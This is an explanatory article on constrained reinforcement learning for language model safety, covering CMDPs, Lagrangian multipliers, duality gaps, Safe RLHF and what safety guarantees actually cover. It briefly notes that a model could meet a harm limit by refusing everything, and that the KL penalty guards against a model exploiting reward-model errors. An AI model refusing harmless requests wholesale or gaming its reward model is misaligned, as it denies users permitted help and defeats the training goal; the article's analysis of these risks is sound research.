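# Constrained reinforcement learning for language model safety: what the theory guarantees and what training practice keeps

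## What is constrained reinforcement learning, and what would a safety guarantee mean?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more measured costs below limits that a designer sets in advance. Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one of them under inequality constraints on the others. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same idea to large language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost.

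Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is as helpful as possible and gives harmful help in at most 1 per cent of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a single number, so the developer has to combine both goals in one expression, helpfulness minus some weight times harmfulness. The weight sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given amount of harm, but the expression doesn't include the 1 per cent limit. The harm rate that a given weight produces depends on the model, the prompts and the course of training, so the developer learns it only afterwards, then changes the weight and trains again. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes this routine for models that read images as well as text, and remarks that it ends at a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that nobody chose.

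*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested how hard it is to find penalty weights that work, using a navigation task of the kind found in video games. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. For each requirement, the researchers tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and they trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, agents met it at every weight, and many also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements together, 2 of 49 agents met both and performed well. With all three, none of 343 did. A finer grid or an expert's guess might have found a working combination, as Roy, Girgis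 and colleagues partly concede, so the experiment does not prove that none exists. It does show how quickly the search grows as requirements are added.

The same complaint about fixed penalties appears in robotics. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, starts from the observation that training with a fixed penalty can still favour a high-reward trajectory that exceeds the cost budget.

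### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequential decision problem. At each step the system is in a state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action (the "Markov" part of the name). A policy π is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

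J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a) to each step and a threshold d. Writing C(π) for the expected total cost, with the same form as J(π), the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own threshold. Han limits both the rate at which the model assists with harmful requests and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, because a model could satisfy the first limit by refusing everything.

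A threshold is most meaningful to a developer when the cost is an indicator, equal to 1 when some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. As Roy and colleagues point out, the average cost is then the frequency of that behaviour, so a developer who wants it to occur at most 1 per cent of the time sets d to 0.01. When the cost is on an arbitrary scale, nobody knows a sensible value for d in advance. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs to expect.

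The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example of a CMDP that no weighting of reward and cost can turn into an ordinary problem. In the left state the policy can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. Only the first step counts, and the average cost must not exceed 0. Three quarters of the episodes begin on the left. Always moving gives an average cost of 0.5, which breaks the limit. Never moving stays within the limit but gives an average reward of only 0.25. The best permitted policy moves from the left state one time in three, which gives an average cost of exactly 0 and an average reward of 0.5.

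No fixed weight on the cost makes moving one time in three the only best policy. With a weight of λ, moving is worth 1 − λ, so the best policy always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all mixtures of the two tie, including those the constraint forbids. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that, for a broad class of problems that contains CMDPs, no reward that stays the same over time captures the goal.

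The example also shows that the solution of a CMDP depends on where episodes start. If only half of the episodes begin on the left, always moving becomes permissible, because its average cost falls to 0. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting point, but a constrained one may not. This matters a good deal for language models, because a chatbot's starting points are its prompts.

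The usual way to handle the unknown weight is to adjust it during training. A Lagrangian method trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, raising the multiplier λ when the cost is above the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below.

### A language model as a policy

Researchers fit a language model into this scheme in two ways. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes the token-level version. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy is the model's output probabilities. An episode ends when the model produces its end-of-text token or, in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), when the text reaches a maximum length.

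The other version treats the whole response as one action. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and a score for the finished text arrives at the end. The constrained problem shrinks to

maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ d,

where the average runs over prompts from the training set and responses that the model samples. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, the first combination of constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback by their own account, wrote the problem at this level, and the objective has changed little since. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it over with a threshold d that the user specifies, and tests it on a small model of 70 million parameters.

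When the only score comes at the end and γ is 1, both versions give every policy the same expected reward and the same expected cost, so the choice between them affects the algorithm but not the problem. At the token level, a training method can try to identify which words caused the penalty, and a separate safeguard can intervene mid-sentence.

### The standard training pipeline

Constrained methods for language models modify an existing procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a model trained to predict text and has three stages.

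In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it gives high probability to similar responses. The resulting model is usually also the reference model π₀ for the last stage.

Next comes the reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and a network R learns to give each response a score that accounts for their choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

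P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x,y₁) / ( exp R(x,y₁) + exp R(x,y₂) ) = σ( R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made are as likely as possible under the formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every response's score doesn't change the result. This doesn't matter when the aim is to maximise the score, but a limit needs a fixed point on the scale, and comparisons such as "this response is more harmful than that one" don't provide one. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked their annotators whether each response was safe in itself, judged against 14 categories of harm, and fitted the cost model so that a cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe. Every claim that a language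 model meets a cost limit depends on a fixed point of this kind.

The last stage is policy optimisation. The model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards responses with high scores. The objective is

maximise E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Peng and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model from drifting too far and from exploiting any errors in the reward model.

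In constrained training the penalty has a useful side effect. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) derives the form of the best policy when the multiplier has its optimal value λ*. With harm written as a cost, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (R(x,y) − λ* C(x,y)) / β ).

The best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities, raising them for helpful responses and lowering them for costly ones. For any given λ there is exactly one such policy, and it is stochastic, so the tie that caused the problem in the two-state example cannot arise. However, nobody knows λ* in advance, and a neural network may be able to represent the ideal policy only approximately. A suitable λ* exists if strong duality holds, which relies on Slater's condition, the assumption that some policy stays strictly below the cost limit.

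Most training in this stage uses one of two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the score that a partly written response will get. The difference between the actual and predicted scores, called the advantage, determines which tokens become more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO's defining feature, a clipped objective. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective, which discourages excessively large updates.

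Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and then applies a clipped update much like PPO's. Removing the value model saves memory, but GRPO often needs many more responses per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

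Both algorithms have constrained versions. Dai and colleagues built theirs on PPO, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attaches multipliers to GRPO.

### Four meanings of "safe"

A guarantee that a model "satisfies its safety constraint" can mean at least four things.

The CMDP defined above gives safety on average: E[C(x,y)] ≤ d. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01, a model that gives harmful responses to ten of 1,000 requests meets the limit. It would still meet the limit if all ten requests were about the same poison and the model gave a harmful answer every time anyone asked about it.

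Developers observe only a sample, not the true average, so a safety guarantee with stated statistical confidence takes the form "with probability at least 95 per cent over the draw of the sample, this procedure certifies no model whose harm rate is above the limit". Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 3,000 fresh prompts, drawn independently from the population of interest, and finds no harmful response. If the true harm rate were 0.1 per cent, this result would occur slightly less than 5 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000), so the developer can claim a rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

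An ordinary error bar around an experimental result is different from a safety guarantee. Han reports that held-out harm on 1,037 adversarial prompts fell from 8.9 to 4.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points for the fall. That is good evidence that one training method beat another, but it doesn't guarantee that the harm rate will stay below any particular limit.

Safety for every response means C(x,y) ≤ d for each prompt x and each response y that the model can produce. A hospital that wants an assistant never to recommend a lethal dose needs this kind of safety, because a low average of C can still allow some lethal recommendations. Peng and colleagues call a model that meets this standard "critically safe", as opposed to "expected safe". *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for the same standard, since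 "almost surely" means "with probability one" in mathematics. The standard is strict because a language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible string a nonzero probability.

Another meaning of safety is that the constraint holds throughout training. A delivery robot may hit a dozen people while learning a policy that never hits anyone, so the finished policy can be safe in the three other senses even when training was not. Roy and colleagues observe that most research on CMDPs has been about keeping the constraint satisfied during exploration, and *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) names keeping total violations low over training as a goal of the field.

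A theorem about one of these does not imply the others, except that if every response meets the limit, so does the average. A proof that training converges to a policy with average cost below d does not rule out repeated harm on a particular prompt, quantify what a finite test can establish, or cover the model's behavior before convergence. A bound on total violations during training does not guarantee that the final model meets the limit, since the violations may all occur in the last few updates.

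Researchers sometimes switch between meanings of a safety guarantee within a page. Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to ensure that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average across responses, and their algorithm is designed to solve this second problem.

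## What do the theorems about Lagrangian methods promise?

The theorems about Lagrangian methods concern a limit on the average cost, the version of the problem that Dai and colleagues ended up solving. They show that training on reward minus λ times cost, with the right λ, reaches the same value as solving the constrained problem directly. They also bound the error that remains when the policy is a neural network. Most of the theorems describe an optimal value or an average over training, so applying them to the model that a developer deploys requires further assumptions.

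### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The Lagrangian puts the reward, the cost and the threshold into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy's cost is above the threshold, raising λ lowers L without limit. If the cost is within the threshold, the lowest value of L is J(π), at λ = 0. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

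A Lagrangian method solves the problem in the opposite order:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ].

This order is convenient because, for a fixed λ, the inner maximisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Its optimal value for each λ is the dual function, D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Changing the order cannot lower the value. The best permitted policy has a cost of at most d, so for every λ its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. D(λ) is at least as large as that Lagrangian, so it is an upper bound on the best permitted reward. Minimising over λ gives the lowest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best permitted reward, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

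One round of training has two steps. With λ fixed, the algorithm improves the policy on r − λc. It then estimates the new policy's average cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( C(π) − d ) ),

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 0.01, the measured rate is 0.04 and η is 10. The multiplier rises by 0.3, and harm weighs more in the next round. If the rate then falls to 0.005, the multiplier drops by 0.05.

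Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier λ from becoming negative. Without it, λ can fall below 0 when the average cost is well below the threshold, and training then rewards harmful responses until the average cost rises to the threshold. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier method for language models omits the maximum and so may not solve the original problem.

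The update is gradient descent on the dual function D, because the slope of D at λ is d − C(π_λ), where π_λ is the best policy for that λ. Gradient descent suits D because D is convex and has only one variable per constraint. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex, so D has no false minima. This is true for every class of policies, including neural networks. The difficult part is the inner maximisation, which means finding π_λ.

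### Why the duality gap is zero

Strong duality is a standard property of convex problems, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing two buttons in turn, and the episode ends if it skips either. A policy that always presses earns 1, and one that never presses earns 0. The policy halfway between them presses each button with probability 0.5, so it earns 0.25 on average. If the problem were convex, that policy would earn at least 0.5.

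Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof uses the outcomes of policies rather than action probabilities. In the button problem, choosing between the two policies with a coin toss before each episode would earn 0.5 on average. A single policy can earn the same by pressing the first button half the time and always pressing the second after pressing the first.

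The same construction works in general. An occupation measure records the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these shares. Paternain and colleagues rely on earlier work by Vivek Borkar, which established that the occupation measures of all policies form a convex set. So for any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy with exactly the mixture's expected reward and cost.

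The argument can be pictured by plotting every policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Because mixtures are available, the points fill a convex region, and its upper edge, which gives the best reward at each cost limit, has no dents. For a given λ, the dual function is the height, at cost d, of the line with slope λ that rests on top of the region. If the edge had a dent at d, every such line would pass above it, and the distance from the dent up to the lowest line would be the duality gap. Without dents, some line touches the edge at d, so the gap is zero. The slope of that line is the optimal multiplier λ*, and tightening the limit by a small amount lowers the best reward by λ* times that amount.

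Slater's condition requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, which guarantees that a finite λ* exists. This rules out setting the limit at the lowest achievable value, the left end of the region, where the upper edge can be vertical and no line with a finite slope would touch it. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* remarks that such a policy is not hard to obtain in practice. This is plausible for a limit on average harm, since a model can refuse a great deal, but the condition can easily fail when the limit applies to every response.

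The zero duality gap also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the agent must meet its constraint for every transition probability in a range. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. A chatbot's transitions only append tokens, so this matters mainly for models that act on an outside environment whose responses are uncertain.

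### The closed form for language models

The KL penalty makes the language model problem much easier to analyse. Treat the whole response as one action, and fix λ and a prompt x. Write

Z_λ(x) = E[ exp( (R(x,y) − λ C(x,y)) / β ) ],

where the average runs over responses y from the reference model π₀. Now take the reweighted reference model described earlier, with any λ in place of λ*:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( (R(x,y) − λ C(x,y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x).

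A little algebra gives, for every policy π,

E[ R − λC ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_λ itself, and what remains is the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β E[ ln Z_λ(x) ],

with the average now over prompts.

Huang and colleagues derived this explicit dual function and its curvature, which is the rate at which its slope changes. For a single cost, the slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ, and the curvature is 1/β times the variance of the cost among the responses that π_λ gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the cost varies between responses to the same prompt, the curvature is positive and there is only one best multiplier. If the cost depended on the prompt alone, the model's behaviour could not affect it, and λ would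 have no effect on the model.

The formula for D uses only responses from the reference model, so a developer can find λ before training anything. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with existing reward and cost models, and minimised D on those scores. They then trained a separate model for each of eight safety margins, fixing λ at the computed value. On test prompts, the safety gains were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their constraints. The cost model used to compute λ also scored the test responses, so the experiment tests the optimisation but not the cost model.

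Their constraint also differs slightly from C ≤ d, in that it requires the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin. The margin depends only on differences between scores, so the cost scale needs no fixed zero. But the constraint controls only how much safer the model becomes, so the final level of harm depends on how harmful the reference model was.

### An example with two responses

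This example has a single prompt with two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. Response A is helpful but harmful, with reward 1 and cost +1. Response B is a refusal, with reward 0 and cost −1. β is set to 1.

The closed form gives A a weight of exp(1 − λ) and B a weight of exp(λ), so the probability of A is σ(1 − 2λ), where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Without a constraint λ is 0, and the model gives response A 73 per cent of the time. Each cost limit has its own multiplier:

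| Limit on average cost | λ | Probability of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 1.60 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The zero duality gap is easy to check for the limit of 0. The dual function is ln( ½ exp(1 − λ) + ½ exp(λ) ), which equals 0.62 at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at λ = 0.5. The best permitted policy gives each response half of the time. Its average reward is 0.5 and its KL penalty is 0, so its objective value is also 0.5.

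Slater's condition fails if the limit is −1, because only a policy that never gives response A meets this limit and no policy goes below it. The probability of response A, σ(1 − 2λ), shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so the multiplier would rise forever.

Gradient descent finds the multiplier quickly here. With a limit of 0, a step size of 0.5 and a start at λ = 0, the multiplier moves to 0.23, 0.36, 0.43 and 0.47. Over these four rounds, the average cost falls from 0.46 to 0.07. Each update roughly halves the multiplier's remaining distance to 0.5. The policy converges along with the multiplier, so a developer who stops late in training gets a model whose average cost is very close to the limit.

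### What happens without the KL penalty

For a general β, the probability of A is σ((1 − 2λ)/β). As β shrinks, the change from A to B becomes more abrupt. At β = 0.01, moving λ from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.12. At β = 0, the best policy always gives A when λ is below 0.5 and always gives B when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.5, every mixture of A and B is equally good, as in the two-state CMDP described earlier.

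With a limit of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the multiplier update starts at λ = 0 and raises λ to 0.6 over three rounds in which the policy always gives A. The policy then always gives B for one round, which lowers λ to 0.4, so the policy returns to A and the cycle continues indefinitely. The average cost over many rounds approaches 0 and meets the limit, but the policy in any one round has a cost of +1 or −1.

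With the limit at −0.8, each round of A raises λ by 0.36 and each round of B lowers it by 0.04, so the run settles into a repeating cycle of one round of A and nine rounds of B. The average cost over the cycle is exactly −0.8, but a developer who stopped on the round of A would deploy a model that gives the harmful response every time.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reports the same switching in a monitoring task. An agent had to spend at least one third of its time at each of two sites and as much time as possible at a base between them. When the agent followed the best policy for the current multipliers, its probability of staying at one of the sites jumped between 0 and 1 as that site's multiplier crossed 1. Averaged over all rollouts, the agent spent the required third of its time at that site, but no single policy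 met the requirement.

The switching also continued, but more slowly, with the more usual method, which takes a small gradient step on the policy in each round instead of finding the best one. In a run of 400,000 rollouts, the multiplier crossed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy had to relearn its behaviour and changed only at about rollout 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, so the temporary violations were larger.

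Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a theorem that fits these results. If someone keeps updating the multiplier and acting on the best policy for its current value, the long-run average of each constraint meets its limit with probability one, and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's score can be from its limit. These guarantees do not cover the policy at any particular step. The zero duality gap does not provide such a guarantee either, because it concerns values rather than policies. The best permitted policies are among the maximisers of L at λ*, but many policies that break the constraint may be too.

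The developer can restore the guarantee by storing the policies from many training steps and picking one at random for each conversation. The average cost then meets the limit, but the developer has to keep every stored model. Averaging the models' weights is not a substitute because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the guarantee concerns the average of the policies, not of their parameters. They propose instead that the policy take the multiplier λ as an input and that λ keep updating during deployment.

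For a language model, the KL penalty is the more natural remedy, but its strength β must be large enough relative to the step size. In the two-response example with a limit of 0, the dual function has a curvature of 1/β at its minimum, so gradient descent settles there only if the step size is below 2β. A step size of 0.5 therefore converges at β = 1 but oscillates at β = 0.1. This calculation assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for λ in every round. When the updates are less exact, algorithms such as the one in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) are meant to make the last iterate converge.

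### What changes when the policy is a neural network

The closed form describes a policy that can give any probability to any response, separately for each prompt. A language model has to produce all of these probabilities from one set of weights, and the problem is no longer convex in those weights. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on lost reward and constraint violation for a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it leaves the extension to parametrised policies to future work because of this non-convexity.

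The usual way around the difficulty is to measure how closely the network can imitate an ideal policy. The parametrisation gap ν is the largest error it has to make: for every policy there are weights such that, in each state, the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most ν. Paternain and colleagues show that the lowest dual value the network can reach, D_θ*, then satisfies

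J* ≥ D_θ* ≥ J* − ( B₀ + λ_ν B ) · ν / (1 − γ),

where J* is the best permitted reward over all policies, and B₀ and B are bounds on the reward and the cost at each step. The multiplier λ_ν belongs to a slightly stricter problem, with the limit tightened by Bν/(1 − γ). The result assumes bounded rewards and costs, Slater's condition, and a network that comes within ν of every policy. If no policy can meet the tightened limit, λ_ν is infinite and the bound is empty.

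The factor 1/(1 − γ) is there because small errors accumulate over an episode. The paper defines J and C as discounted totals, but its lemma about occupation measures supports the bound only for discounted averages per step, which are the totals multiplied by 1 − γ. For totals, the lemma gives a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). Even for averages, the bound can be loose. If rewards and costs are at most 1, λ_ν is 2, γ is 0.99 and ν is 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.3, while the highest possible average reward is 1.

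Treating the whole response as one action removes this factor. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the gap for the KL-penalised problem by (M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν, where M bounds the reward and the costs and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. Here ν must also cover the error in the KL penalty. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of nearly the same form for models that write database queries.

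Paternain and colleagues illustrated the duality gap with an agent that had to cross a river by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring positions as one, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and the agent could not learn a successful policy with the largest groups.

In the same experiment, the duality gap vanished when each round used the exact best policy. When each round took only a single gradient step, the gap shrank more slowly and, as their theory predicts, the method converged only to a neighbourhood of zero. Their convergence theorem requires the policy in every round to come within a fixed error δ of the best achievable Lagrangian, whatever the value of λ. The dual value then ends up outside the range that ν allows by at most the sum of δ, a term proportional to η, and a chosen accuracy.

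The theorem also bounds the number of rounds. The bound is the squared distance from the starting multiplier to the best one, divided by 2η times the chosen accuracy. If λ has to move from 0 to 1.6 with a step size η of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound is 1,280 rounds, each a nearly complete reinforcement learning run. Practical algorithms instead update the policy and the multiplier together. Their proofs assume that the multiplier changes so slowly that it is effectively constant while the policy adapts.

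### From a near-optimal value to a policy near the limit

A small duality gap still does not show that the network meets the constraint. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, address this question for supervised learning. They compare the network that is best at its own optimal multiplier, λ_θ, with the ideal solution that has no parametrisation gap. With one constraint, their bound on the difference in cost is

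( C_network − C_ideal )² ≤ 2bMν (1 + λ_θ) ( 1 + √(b/a) )²,

where M limits how fast the losses change with the model's predictions, and a and b are the smallest and largest curvatures of the ideal problem's dual function between the two optimal multipliers. The ideal solution meets the constraint, so this difference also limits the network's violation.

The curvature matters because the parametrisation gap changes the dual function slightly and so moves its minimum. On a flat dual function, where a is small, a slight change in height can move the minimum a long way, by a distance proportional to √(ν/a). The largest curvature b then determines how much the cost changes over that distance. The two-response example with a small β shows the danger of a large b, since a shift of 0.02 in λ was enough to turn a mostly harmful policy into a mostly safe one. *Alignment of large language models with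 constrained learning* also finds a distance of order √ν between the optimal multipliers for language models. Because of the square root, the parametrisation gap has to shrink by a factor of 100 for the bound on the violation to shrink by a factor of 10.

Elenter and colleagues need stronger assumptions than those used to prove a zero duality gap. The objective must be strongly convex in the model's predictions, meaning it curves by at least a minimum amount in every direction. In the language model problem, the KL penalty supplies this curvature. No constraint may be redundant at the optimum. Slater's condition also becomes stricter, because some predictor must have constraint values strictly below both the limits and the values reached by the solutions being compared.

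They tested the theory on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with constraints that required predictions to stay nearly unchanged when the recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was violated in 85 per cent of the remaining iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary point would usually have produced a model that broke a constraint. But the violations were small. The last iterate was never far from a predictor that chose at random among stored models, and larger networks reduced the violation by up to a factor of ten. The networks had two layers, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about language models.

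### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Besides bounded rewards and costs, the results above rely on six assumptions.

1. The cost is known. The multiplier responds to the measured average cost, so if the measurement misses one harmful response in every hundred, training settles at a true harm rate that is 0.01 above the limit.

2. The prompt distribution is fixed. Both the constraint and the dual function are averages over prompts, and the best λ for one mixture of prompts can be too small for a mixture with more dangerous requests.

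3. Slater's condition holds. The closer the threshold is to the lowest achievable cost, the larger λ* tends to be, and the bounds for neural networks loosen as the multiplier grows.

4. The policy class is rich. The weights must be able to represent nearly every policy, to within ν. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that determining ν is not straightforward in general, so for a real language model these bounds show how the error scales but do not give a usable number.

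5. Policy optimisation is nearly exact. The policy must come within δ of the best Lagrangian value for every λ, including values that the multiplier passes through only briefly. A few gradient steps per round do not ensure this.

6. The guarantee concerns an average over training steps, or a random choice among stored policies. Applying it to the last iterate requires something more, such as a KL penalty that is strong enough for the step size, together with nearly exact optimisation.

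## How has constrained reinforcement learning been applied to language models?

Most constrained training methods for language models are based on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues built on PPO in 2023. Safe RLHF follows the Lagrangian method closely. Later methods keep the limit on average cost but replace PPO with training on pairs of responses, which takes less compute. They differ mainly in how they find the multiplier. Dai and colleagues support their method only with experiments. The later papers also prove theorems, but only for policies that are easier to optimise than a neural network.

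### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

An annotator choosing the better of two responses must weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer, where a complete, well-structured answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. If the annotator gives a single verdict, the reward model learns that annotator's trade-off, and no multiplier can separate the two goals afterwards.

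Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate labels. Annotators labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 categories, which include hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The categories came from BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset that several of the same researchers had released earlier in 2023 with the same kinds of label.

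Annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. A model trained with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. Let y₁ be the more harmful of two responses and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response that annotators marked as unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

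−ln σ( C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂) ) − ln σ( s₁ C(x,y₁) ) − ln σ( s₂ C(x,y₂) ).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for the harmlessness ranking. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero. For example, an unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as further comparisons, each with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe whose cost is always zero.

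Both parts of the loss seem to matter. When the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less. They argue that the rankings give training a direction to improve in, while the labels determine when the multiplier rises and falls.

### From every response to the average

As described earlier, Dai and colleagues gave up their original limit on every response, C(x,y) ≤ 0, for a limit on the average:

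E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0.

In this formula, d is a safety margin intended to control how likely harmful responses are. The threshold on the average cost is −d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds.

A margin makes the limit on average cost stricter but does not restore the limit on each response. For example, a model whose responses cost +5 one time in ten and −4 otherwise has an average cost of −3.1, which meets the stricter threshold. Peng and colleagues later re-evaluated Safe RLHF with the difference between average and per-response limits in mind. The successors described below still limit the average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives the same reason as Safe RLHF, that the per-response problem is hard to solve with neural networks because the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero.

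### Updating the model and the multiplier

Safe RLHF runs PPO with two advantages, one for reward and one for cost. It subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce very large updates. It also splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. Apart from PPO's clipping, the model is then maximising

E[ R − λC ] − ½ β (1 + λ) KL(π ‖ π₀).

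The theorems in the previous section assume a fixed KL penalty, but here the penalty grows with the multiplier λ. With the paper's β = 0.1, the penalty's strength is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 3. Raising λ therefore also pulls the model back towards the reference model, which in the first round gave harmful responses about half of the time. Training also uses a loss term that is not part of the constrained problem, to keep the model close to its original instruction data.

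The multiplier update, which appears in an appendix, works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ ( E[C] + d ).

Dai and colleagues estimated E[C] with a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs. They set α to 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, and started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds. The update changes the logarithm of λ, so λ stays positive and they don't need to take its maximum with zero.

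The logarithm also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. Suppose the average cost is one point above the threshold and α is 0.04. One update raises the multiplier by about 0.04 when λ = 1, but by only 0.0004 when λ = 0.1. So if λ shrinks while the model stays safe for a long time, a new violation can last for many updates before the penalty is large enough to matter.
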